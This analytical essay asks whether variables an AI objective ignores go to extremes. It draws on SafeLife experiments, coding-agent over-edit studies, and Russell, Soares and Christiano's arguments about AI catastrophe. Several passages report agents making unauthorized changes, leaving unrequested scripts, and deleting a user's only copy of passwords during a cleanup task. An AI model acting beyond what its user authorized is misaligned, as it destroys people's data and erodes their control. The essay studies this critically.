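The forum post that found Russell's sentence "not immediately obvious" also argues that a modest target isn't enough. Let v be the day's output and let the agent maximize the average of −(v − 15)². Write v − 15 as (v − E[v]) + (E[v] − 15), where E[v] is average output. When we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears, because v − E[v] averages zero. This leaves

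E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The agent can bring the second term to zero by doing its job, but the first term still rewards it for making output steadier. The post concludes that the agent might build excess capacity, take over its supply chain and remove people who could get in the way.

For example, suppose one machine makes 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, for a score of −4. Spreading the work over n machines that vary independently, each with the same relative error, cuts the variance to 4/n. Four machines score −1, and 100 score −0.04. Because 4/n never reaches zero, the agent can't fully satisfy this objective, although a target of 15 widgets looks as easy to satisfy as the crops' need for 60 units of water. An exact maximizer will therefore use every machine it can get. One that accepts any score within 0.04 of the best possible can stop at 100.

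The argument applies only if output is noisy and the agent can reduce the noise. A plan that always produced exactly 15 widgets would score 0, and more control could not improve on that. If output varied just as much under every plan, the first term would be constant and favour none of them. A weak agent might make its output less steady by trying to seize its suppliers, in which case it would score better under the same formula by leaving them alone. The incentive therefore depends on the agent's capability, and this dependence isn't apparent from an ordinary quota.

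How much extra machines help also depends on the shape of the target. Suppose the agent scores 1 for any output from 10 to 20 and 0 otherwise. If the noise is normally distributed, one machine misses this range about 1.2% of the time and four miss it less than once in a million days, so adding more would barely help. If random events never shift output by more than 5 widgets, one machine never misses.

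Even where the argument applies, it shows only that the agent minimizes the variance, not that it pushes everything in its surroundings to an extreme. A supplier who already delivers on time every day adds no variance, so the agent gains nothing by changing anything about them.

### The SafeLife experiment

In about 2021, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh measured what trained agents did to something their reward ignored, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. The agents were far simpler than today's, but the reward was fully known and the experiment included a random agent for comparison.

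The experiments used SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square is alive or dead, and the grid updates at every step. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy life in adjacent squares.

The agent had to build living patterns on marked blue squares and then walk to an exit, which opened once it had filled more than half of them. It earned a point for each live cell it created on a blue square, lost a point for each one it destroyed there, and earned one more for reaching the exit. An episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. Most grids also contained green cells that were alive from the start. The researchers wanted the agent to leave these alone, but nothing that happened to them affected the reward.

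Burden and colleagues distinguish two properties of side effects that roughly match the paint and the wetland. *Effect indifference* means that the system is indifferent to something people don't want it to do. A *reward trade-off* typically arises when the agent can use limited resources that it shares with others. The green cells can have both properties. Disturbing a distant cell doesn't affect the reward, but if a cell blocks the agent's way, like the vase, the agent may gain by destroying it.

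To score the damage, the researchers ran the grid forward for 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, and compared it with a run of the same total length in which the agent had never existed. For each square, they worked out how often it held a green cell in each case. They then calculated the least "work" needed to turn one pattern into the other, using a measure called earth mover's distance, and divided by the average number of green cells in the world without the agent. A score of 0 means no disturbance, and destroying every green cell gives 1. In their example, an agent places one cell beside a group of green cells and four of the seven on the board die, for a score of 4/7, or about 0.57. (The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply.)

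The researchers trained agents with two standard methods, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. They tested each agent on 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty levels, alongside an agent that chose actions uniformly at random.

| Agent | Episodes passed | Average reward (share of maximum) | Exploration rate | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.069 | 0.229 |
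| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.110 | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.121 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.130 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.148 | 0.243 |
| Uniformly random | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.688 |

Every trained agent did less than half as much damage to the ignored green cells as the random agent. Between 5 and 30 million training steps, the average reward rose for both DQN and PPO, but the damage rose only slightly for DQN and fell for PPO. If maximizing the reward pushed the green cells towards destruction, we would expect the best agents to destroy the most.

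The trained agents seem to have done less damage than the random agent mostly because they covered much less of the grid. Dividing each side-effect score by the exploration rate gives 2.0 for the random agent and between 1.6 and 3.3 for the trained ones. This is a crude comparison of averages, but it gives no sign that the trained agents did less damage to the cells they came across.

The trained agents' scores also varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.34 to 0.39, so many episodes must have scored near 0 and a minority much higher. For PPO, damage increased with reward up to about 0.4 of the maximum and then slowly declined. Burden and colleagues suggest that agents did the most damage when they had only partly learned the task.

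The random agent's score of 0.688 is the closest to an extreme in the table, though the agent wasn't pursuing any objective. Random movements can affect a lot in SafeLife because one misplaced cell can set off a chain of deaths in the fragile green patterns. Marklund's untrained robot, by contrast, left the painting on the wall because its random movements couldn't reach it.

The experiment can't separate indifference from obstruction, because the same green cells could be irrelevant in one place and in the way in another. Comparing these grids with otherwise identical ones in which the agent can walk through green cells could separate the two, since any extra damage in the original grids would come from the obstruction.

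### Training a model only to be correct

Language models that repair computer programs provide a more recent test. The reward usually depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests. It ignores how much of the program the model rewrote, which matters to whoever reviews the changes.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on this kind of reward and tracked the *edit cost*, the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the faulty program. The models got better at repairing programs, but their edit cost eventually rose past 0.6. The researchers then trained the same models with a penalty on larger edits. The penalty applied only to correct repairs, and only when the model was already solving a problem often enough.

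The table gives their results for the larger model. The last column counts only correct repairs that changed no more of the program than the reference solution did. Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.

| Language and reward | Correct repairs | Correct repairs with small edits |
|---|---|---|
| Python, before training | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Python, correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Python, correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% |
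| Verilog, before training | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Verilog, correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog, correctness and edit size | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training consistently pushed the model toward larger repairs, though its reward ignored repair size. In Verilog, about 64% of the model's correct repairs were small before training, and 12% were afterwards. That shift is too large and too one-sided to be random drift.

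It's less clear why the large rewrites happened. If they were necessary for success, penalizing them should have reduced the number of correct repairs. It didn't for the larger model. The smaller model's rate of correct repairs fell by 1.5 percentage points in Python and rose by 4.7 in Verilog. So by the end of training, the models could make small edits with little or no loss of correctness.

A more likely explanation is the one behind the paint changes in the consultant's drafts. If attempts with larger rewrites happened to pass more often early in training, rewarding them would have made large rewrites more common, even though smaller repairs could have worked just as well. Ke and colleagues similarly say that the models made large changes to "hit" a correct solution instead of locating the error. Their results don't show which attempts succeeded early on, so this remains a guess.

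An edit cost of 0.6 is high but not extreme, because replacing every line would give a value of about 1, and adding lines could raise it further.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found a similar benefit from including edit size in the reward. They measured how much more of a program a model changed than the smallest known repair required, with 0 meaning no excess. A small model trained only on correctness had an average excess of 0.189, compared with 0.050 for one whose reward also penalized excess edits. The second model also repaired slightly more programs, 78.2% against 73.5%. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so we can't tell whether the correctness reward raised the excess or left it unchanged.

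Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial models on 400 short Python functions, half of which needed a change to only one token (a word or symbol of code). In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when a one-line fix was enough. Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195, ranging from 0.06 to 0.44. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average to 0.131 and slightly increased the number of successful repairs. These figures are weaker evidence about ignored variables than the training experiments are, because we don't know whether the companies' rewards depended on edit size.

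### What current agents change without being asked

The same uncertainty applies to finished coding agents, which work through a whole software project. We can still ask whether the things their users didn't mention stay the same, drift or go to an extreme.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful sets of changes by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a standard set of Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the models' blocks of program code were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. On a set of longer tasks, the figures were 20% and 21%.

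That is close to what people do and far from an extreme, although on the Python tasks the agents scored a few points below the developers on a stricter check that also compared how the programs behaved. On the longer tasks, models that solved more problems tended to leave more unneeded code (rank correlation 0.59), but there was no such relationship on the Python tasks. If the pattern persists, it would suggest that extra code grows with capability on hard problems, though 17 models are too few to be confident.

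*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents also left unrequested scripts behind in up to 79% of runs on system tasks and changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. The scripts look like by-products, since an agent may write one to test its work, and deleting it afterwards earns nothing. These maximum rates measure how often such changes occurred, not how large they were.

In office tasks, agents made unauthorized changes more often when a record was coupled to others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorized. The agent made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 9.4% when the record stood alone, about 22% when it belonged to a series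 or thread, and 21% when related records existed in other tools.

Unrequested changes were therefore more common when records were linked, but the links don't play the same role as the vase, because commenting on a linked ticket doesn't help an agent answer a customer's email. The link probably makes the extra action look relevant. The changes were also few, with 421 unauthorized changes across the 337 runs that had a violation, or about 1.2 per run. An agent that drove the ignored records to an extreme would have altered far more of them.

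The benchmark uses situations chosen to invite such mistakes, so its rates don't apply to ordinary work. In 45 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous, and any change made before asking the user counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that unrequested changes were rare in an audit of about 5,800 runs on simpler business tasks.

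Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, also found mostly restraint. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another language model continue as the user and steer the agent into a situation where it might overreach. Three recent models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a 1-to-10 scale of how far they went beyond what the user wanted. About 70% of cases scored 1, and a few much higher scores raised the average.

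One of the rare bad cases involves an extreme. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to clean up a directory of five files, two of which were rubbish. The agent deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. The test of success checked only that the rubbish was gone, so the other three files were uncoupled from the score, and deleting them neither raised nor lowered it. The agent may have deleted them because one sweeping command is easier than picking out two files, or because it took "clean up" to mean everything.

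Telling agents what they may touch appears to greatly reduce unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes about 7,500 test runs in which one widely used coding agent took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do. Without that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%.

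## Why an arbitrary value can do harm without being extreme

An ignored variable can do damage far from either end of its range. Suppose an office thermostat runs from 5 to 45 degrees Celsius, and people can work comfortably between 17 and 25. If a power cut resets it to a random temperature, with every setting equally likely, the office will be too hot or too cold 80% of the time. The setting will be within 2 degrees of either end only 10% of the time, so most of the bad settings are intermediate ones, such as 12 or 33 degrees.

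In this example, the power cut changed the thermostat setting. An optimizer that is merely indifferent to the thermostat has no reason to touch it. Indifference might still be dangerous without any push towards extremes. If the optimizer's objective favours no particular temperature, the office may end up with a bad one.

### Why random changes tend to be for the worse

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average. They argue that our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to do great harm than great good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) attributes this fit to people, who have usually been arranging a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. The argument therefore applies only to variables that people have shaped or come to rely on. Nobody arranged the pebbles in the farm's stream, so shuffling them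 probably does no harm.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose people's satisfaction with a variable z is −(z − c)², where c is the ideal value, and a random change e is as likely to be up as down, with standard deviation s. Then

(z + e − c)² = (z − c)² + 2e(z − c) + e².

The middle term averages zero, so satisfaction falls by s² on average, however far z was from the ideal. This average harm comes from the peaked shape of people's preferences.

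The chance that a change does harm depends on the current value. If an office is at the ideal temperature, any change makes it worse. If it is 4 degrees too warm, a change of 3 degrees in a random direction helps half the time, but a change of 10 degrees makes it worse in either direction.

This matters because people disagree about how good the present world is. In MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay written with Fin Moorhouse argues that many moral views see today's world as an ongoing catastrophe, whether because of factory farming, preventable child deaths or the loss of religious faith. The essay doesn't say that these views rank the world below extinction, though. A world can be far from ideal and still much better than a random rearrangement of it. If the critics are right, small random changes are close to a coin toss, but large ones are still mostly bad. (The exception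 is a variable that is already about as bad as it can be. If the thermostat is stuck at 45, resetting it at random can hardly hurt.)

Amodei and colleagues suggest building this argument into the agent by making it uncertain about its reward and giving it a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. The agent would then have a reason to leave the thermostat alone, much as a tiny repainting cost gave the farm manager a reason to keep the pump house at shade 0.4. The designers would still have to define the baseline for measuring changes.

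### How many variables have to change

Suppose people rely on 20 independent variables. Each has an acceptable value now, and 90% of its range is acceptable. The table shows what happens if something resets different numbers of these variables to values chosen uniformly at random from their ranges.

| Variables reset | Chance that all 20 are acceptable | Average number unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
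| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 12% | 2 |

Indifference by itself leaves us in the top row, since variables that nobody touches mostly keep their values. If each variable has an independent chance q of being reset, the chance that all 20 are acceptable is (1 − 0.1q)²⁰, which is about 90% when q is 5% and 36% when q is 50%. The last row, 0.9²⁰, is the case where q is 100%. So the danger depends mainly on q, which we can't infer from the optimizer's indifference alone.

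The chance that all the variables stay acceptable also depends on whether they change independently. If one event resets all 20 together, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 90%. With three variables, it must be between 70% and 90%.

The bottom row usually doesn't apply in full to a new design, even though a new design has no old values to keep. An architect who plans a hospital has to choose a width for every door, but architects rarely choose uniformly at random from everything a builder could make. They copy what worked elsewhere. An AI system that reweights a starting distribution does something similar, because the ignored details keep the conditional distribution they had at the start. If that distribution came from human designs, most of the doors will be wide enough for a bed.

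### When value depends on every part

Resetting all 20 variables leaves an average of two at unacceptable values. People could then lose a tenth of what they care about, or nearly all of it, depending on how the variables combine.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He doesn't claim this of every dimension: "Not every single blow will shatter all value".

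*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. Only a quarter of five-factor futures are worth more than 0.034.

In this model, a future can be nearly worthless without any extreme values, because five factors of 0.5 give a product of about 0.03. The number of changes still matters. If all five factors start at 1 and something redraws just one of them, the expected value is 0.5. If nothing redraws any of them, the value stays at 1, since fragility makes disturbances more harmful but doesn't cause them.

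Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. Variety goes to an extreme rather than an arbitrary value because any time spent on the second-best experience lowers the objective. Variety competes with repetition for time, as the wetland competed with the crops for water. If all experiences scored equally, the mind would be indifferent between them and might replay one or try them all.

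The forum post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile when people are defining them but fairly robust afterwards. If U is a complete account of what people value and W is an unrelated function between 0 and 1, a maximizer of U + W can lose at most one point of U compared with a maximizer of U alone, because W can't make up for a larger loss. If U leaves out something people value, the loss has no such limit. A commenter replies that a variable left out of the objective needn't become scarce. For instance, nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, but the modern world produces a great deal of it.

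### A random policy and a random objective

An AI system could know nothing about what people want in two very different ways, which Marklund and colleagues compare.

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or people's true reward. The paper's untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, follows such a policy. Another example is a coding agent that acts at random on the software of an electricity grid. The agent would need considerable skill just to get one change accepted, so the grid would almost certainly keep running. The paper calls the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, V₀.

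An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about what people want, but a capable agent that knows the environment maximizes it. The function could be a randomly initialized network that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. The best expected true reward from optimizing an uninformed reward function is the *primordial value*, V̄.

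The paper's toy model shows how V̄ can be far below V₀. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes but only 1% of outcomes are safe. An agent that picks a policy without any information is safe 90% of the time. An agent that picks an outcome for reasons unrelated to safety, and then skilfully brings it about, is safe 1% of the time. Roughly, the world keeps working after most things an agent could do, even though it works in only a few of the states it could be in.

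Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold V† that lies between these two levels. This is not the worst possible outcome, since an agent that deliberately minimized people's true reward would typically do much worse than V̄. In their account, the vast majority of outcomes have a true reward near zero, so an agent can cause a catastrophe by moving the world to a typical state.

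Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for a capable agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best uninformed reward function. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads. Each outcome has an average, over the possible environments, of how reliably a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is tiny, the agent can't count on reaching any particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

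In the toy model the σ̄ term drops out. With a threshold of 0.5 and p equal to one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photo file. The information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in 100 is safe, it takes about 7 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger than in the toy model, since describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But picking out a safe outcome would take that much only if safe outcomes as a group were almost as rare as any single outcome.

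The theorem makes three important assumptions:

- The designers fix the proxy in advance, so that it contains no information about the environment beyond what people's preferences already reveal.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Those values are also independent of what the agent can bring about.

Under the second assumption, two futures that differ only in the shade of the pump house have unrelated values, which makes value about as fragile as it could be. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove another version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. In this version, p measures how reliably an agent can reach the easiest group. They argue that reaching that group could be as hard as reaching a single outcome, which is true if the outcomes in each group are all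 attainable in the same environments.

That condition seems doubtful for a group containing every future much like the present. An agent could nearly always reach that group by doing very little, so p would be close to 1. With the toy model's other numbers, the requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.

In the model, the agent disturbs the world because it chooses between whole outcomes and gives the present state no special status. A random network that scores images gives different scores to nearly all of them, so the agent isn't indifferent to what they contain and has a reason to rearrange whatever the camera can see. In the paper's example of a catastrophe, an agent rewarded for fewer power cuts loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. Those limits affect the reward, so this isn't a case of indifference either.

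An indifferent objective would score every outcome the same, so all policies would tie. The model's tie-breaking rule would then select the lowest-numbered distribution over outcomes, and the numbering is unrelated to the current state of the world. With the toy model's percentages, the agent would competently bring about an outcome that has a 1% chance of being safe. If the rule instead selected the lowest-numbered policy, with nothing else changed, the agent would follow an uninformed policy and be safe 90% of the time.

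Staying close to a harmless default can even make a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, an agent with a KL penalty for straying from them can beat V₀. The proxy can contain as little information as one likes, provided the designers choose it and the strength of the penalty well.

### Permitting a disaster and guaranteeing one

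Cross and colleagues define catastrophe more strictly, in a way that separates ignoring a variable from preferring a bad value of it. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimizing it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as optimizing power grows, for every optimizer and every starting distribution that covers all the states. An optimizer is any procedure that leaves the starting distribution unchanged at zero power, never lowers the expected score as power increases, and eventually concentrates on the highest scores. A weaker version of the definition replaces the lowest level with some other ceiling η.

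In one of their examples, an agent at a railway junction can make either of two trains turn. If both turn, they crash. The first two columns of values below are theirs. The last column is for an additional proxy that rewards turning train 1 and ignores train 2.

| Trains that turn | Human value | Catastrophic proxy | Proxy that ignores train 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
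| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both (crash) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A lemma in their appendix covers ties when the number of states is finite. If a proxy is catastrophic with ceiling η, every state that maximizes the proxy must have a human value of at most η. This is because, for any such state, one permissible optimizer puts all its probability on that state as soon as its power is above zero. If the state were worth more than η, human value would stay above η under that optimizer, and the proxy would not meet the definition of catastrophic.

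The proxy that ignores train 2 has two maximizing states, turning train 1 alone (worth 0.4) and a crash (worth 0). The proxy isn't catastrophic, because 0.4 is above the minimum. Maximizing it can't yield more than 0.4, but that loss comes from rewarding the wrong thing for train 1. Ignoring train 2 only makes a crash possible. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all four states equally likely ends up with a crash half the time, or 1% of the time if turning train 1 alone was 99 times as likely as a crash at the start. An optimizer that breaks ties by taking the last row of the table crashes every time.

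The same is true of any proxy that ignores an uncoupled variable. Every value of the variable appears somewhere in the tie set, so if at least one tied state is good, the proxy allows a bad outcome but does not guarantee one. This is limited reassurance, because a proxy whose tie set contained 999 disastrous states and one good one would also not count as catastrophic. Cross and colleagues warn that such proxies can still lead to losses under some optimizers.

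Their catastrophic proxy for the junction is right about three of the four states but gives the crash the highest score. They prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect and some states are better than others, getting one state's value wrong is enough to create such a proxy. For a continuous world, they construct one by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, which they concede isn't "particularly natural". All these proxies rank the worst state above the others, which is the opposite of indifference.

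### What turns indifference into harm

Indifference causes harm only when something else moves the variable. That might be a by-product of the task, a tie-breaking rule used to complete the plan, or a small advantage like the shorter route through the vase. Indifference matters because it removes a reason to prevent the damage. This is more worrying when agents take on larger projects, which affect more things that people rely on. An agent that rebuilds a city could reset thousands of variables without a preference about any of them.

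Other people can also move the variable back. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few. The 0.9²⁰ calculation similarly assumes that nobody steers the variables toward acceptable values. In a real office, someone who finds the thermostat at 33 degrees will turn it down. If 21 degrees serves the optimizer's objective exactly as well as 33, the optimizer has no reason to resist the correction.

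That protection fails if the repair takes away something the optimizer needs, for example by switching the machines off for an hour. It also fails if nobody notices in time, or if the change is permanent. The coding agent that deleted a file of passwords had no reason to stop the user from restoring it, but no other copy existed.

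## Which published arguments confuse indifference with extremity

An argument about AI risk can discuss an ignored variable without making any mistake about it. The mistake is to infer that the variable will go to an extreme merely because the objective omits it. Four questions help to find it:

- Which variable does the argument concern?
- Does the writer claim that the optimizer ignores the variable, that its value is arbitrary, that its value is extreme, or that the result is harmful?
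- Does the writer name a coupling, imply one through an assumption or example, or offer none?
- Would the conclusion still follow if the variable ended up well inside its range?

An argument confuses indifference with extremity if the writer claims that an omitted variable will take an extreme value without showing how that variable is coupled to the objective. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether its conclusion needs the extreme value, and a conclusion about harm often doesn't.

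### Russell's sentence and his later examples

Russell's 2014 sentence fails the test because he makes a general claim that variables outside the objective will "often" take extreme values, but mentions nothing that would push them there. His conclusion that the solution can be "highly undesirable" holds up better, since that can happen whenever a variable lands outside the range people can tolerate. Most of the thermostat's bad settings were not near either end of the dial.

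The old stories he cites don't fit his sentence very well either. King Midas's wish included his food, because he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The sorcerer's apprentice tells a broom to fetch water but not how much, so the broom is maximizing water. The dryness of the floor is an omitted variable, but the floor floods because the water the broom fetches ends up on it.

Russell (2019) repeats the claim in *Human Compatible*. He writes that one of the most common ways a fixed objective goes wrong is by leaving out something people care about, and that the AI will often set the forgotten thing "to an extreme value". This time he gives examples, and each contains a coupling he doesn't mention.

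In one of Russell's examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles per hour. The speed is extreme because every extra mile per hour shortens the trip. If the passenger had asked only to reach an airport 30 miles away within an hour, any average speed of at least 30 miles per hour would have worked, and 180 would have satisfied the request no better than 50. Russell then adds the speed limit to the original request. The car now accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic, so the constraint has shifted the extreme from speed to acceleration. The radio setting doesn't affect travel time, so it could be anything under either request.

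In another example, an AI that has to cure cancer quickly gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds on them. Here people are a resource, because the AI uses them as test subjects. But suppose there are 3 million compounds and each needs 1,000 subjects. Three billion people would be enough, and the AI would have no use for the other 5 billion. It would give everyone tumours only if additional subjects kept speeding up the search.

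Russell's example about the oceans shows indifference rather than extremity. An AI reverses ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. The oxygen loss is a by-product. Its size depends on how much of the reaction it takes to restore the oceans, and the AI gains nothing by using more. Yet this is one of the examples Russell refers to when he introduces his claim about extreme values with the words "as in the examples given above".

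(A quarter may not even be enough for the deaths in his story. People in Bogotá, about 2,600 metres up, already get over a quarter less oxygen from each breath than people at sea level. Halving the oxygen would leave sea level with less than the highest permanent settlements have now, and half is the exact middle of the range.)

Russell's account of social media uses "extreme" in its political sense. He argues that algorithms that maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable, and that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable. But he allows that there may be articles that "die-hard centrists" reliably click on. If centrists were the easiest to predict, the same objective would push users towards the centre. The objective affects users' politics through their predictability, so whether it pushes them to an extreme depends on facts about people that the objective doesn't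 contain.

Shortly after his claim about extreme values, Russell describes a much more general coupling. He writes that money, computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any objective, and that a machine's acquisition of resources "will continue without limit". So the book contains the premise that the 2014 sentence lacks, although he doesn't connect the two.

### Where the writers supply the coupling

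Amodei and colleagues avoid confusing indifference with extremity. They write only of indifference, and they explain why the omitted variable changes at all. Their robot breaks the vase because this lets it work faster, so their argument doesn't require the variable to take an extreme value. They use the word "extreme" for scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought had taken up too much of the discussion of AI accidents.

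Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do claim that omitted variables go to extreme values, and they openly assume the coupling this requires. Their model excludes anything that people care about but that takes no resources to provide. Quoting their first theorem as proof that anything an objective omits will go to its minimum would therefore repeat Russell's mistake.

Their second theorem, about harm, doesn't rely on the first. To prove it, they pick a level of utility and take the state with the highest proxy value among the feasible states that reach that level. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from there frees enough budget to raise the proxy further, so the robot's optimum must fall short of the chosen level. The proof requires that the attribute can go a little lower at that point, but doesn't use the fact that it ends at its minimum.

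A NeurIPS reviewer, in comments published with the paper, objected that it assumes without justification that people's utility rises with every attribute. That assumption affects whether the outcome is bad but not whether it is extreme. Neth points out that the first theorem requires the proxy to increase with the features it includes, but doesn't require this of true utility. If people wanted only a limited amount of an attribute the proxy omits, the robot would still drive that attribute to its minimum.

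Neth's own argument depends on the extreme value. It assumes first that maximizing the proxy minimizes every omitted feature, and second that it would be bad if all of them were at their minimum. If they aren't all at their minimum, the second premise doesn't apply. He quotes Russell's 2014 sentence as the intuition behind this argument, so he evidently reads that sentence as a claim about features that compete for limited resources.

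### Atoms, energy and the meaning of "indifferent"

In perhaps the best-known line about an indifferent AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The second half describes people as a supply of something the AI can use, which couples them to its objective. "Indifferent" here means only that people have no weight in that objective. Their survival still bears on it, whereas the paint was irrelevant to revenue.

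Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper with the Bit Universe example, quotes the line in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about why an AI "truly indifferent" to humanity would destroy it. His reasons involve different kinds of coupling. The AI could burn living things for energy. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze and people would die as a by-product. People would also be an obstacle because they might build a second superintelligence.

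Soares correctly says that an AI would gain energy from burning living things if they yield more than it takes to get at them. The AI could take this energy as well as the sun's, but the gain would be tiny. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output, so an AI that had enclosed the sun would get less energy from burning the entire biosphere than it gets from the sun in half a millisecond.

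An exact maximizer that could always use more energy would burn the biosphere anyway, just as a surcharge of 0.01 was enough to rule out black paint. In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by something like a month. With so little to gain, he argues, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about.

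On the farm, a weight of 4 on the wetland's water didn't protect it because the water was worth 5 to the crops. If Christiano's figures are right, keeping humans alive would take at most a billionth of the AI's resources, so a weight of two billionths on human survival would be enough. Soares answers that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He believes that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, in which case it might replace people with a version it liked better.

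So they disagree about whether the AI would place exactly zero weight on people, and about what exactly it would place any weight on, but not about what a maximizer does with a resource that its objective can always use. Christiano also points out that sparing people could come to require a larger sacrifice. In a conflict between AI systems, a lead of a few days might decide who wins, which would give each side a strong reason to take whatever people depend on. He considers this a more likely cause of human extinction than pure indifference.

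Soares gave a shorter version of his argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He names the coupling, which is the AIs' use of resources, and makes no claim about extremes. On *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Efficiency matters only if the AI has another use for what people consume, so the first argument implies a coupling. The second concerns the question on which Soares and Christiano disagree.

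### A count of eight arguments

The table applies the four questions to these works.

| Work | Omitted variable | Claim about it | Coupling | Needs an extreme value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014 comment | Any variable outside the objective | Often extreme, possibly harmful | None | No |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | Speed, tumours, oxygen | Often extreme, harmful | Implied by the examples | No |
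| Amodei and colleagues | A vase, other surroundings | Ignored, harmful on average | Named: a faster way to do the task | No |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Every attribute outside the proxy | At its minimum, harmful under a further condition | Assumed: a shared budget | No, though attributes must be able to go low |
| Neth | Every feature outside the proxy | At its minimum, harmful under a further condition | Assumed: a shared budget | Yes |
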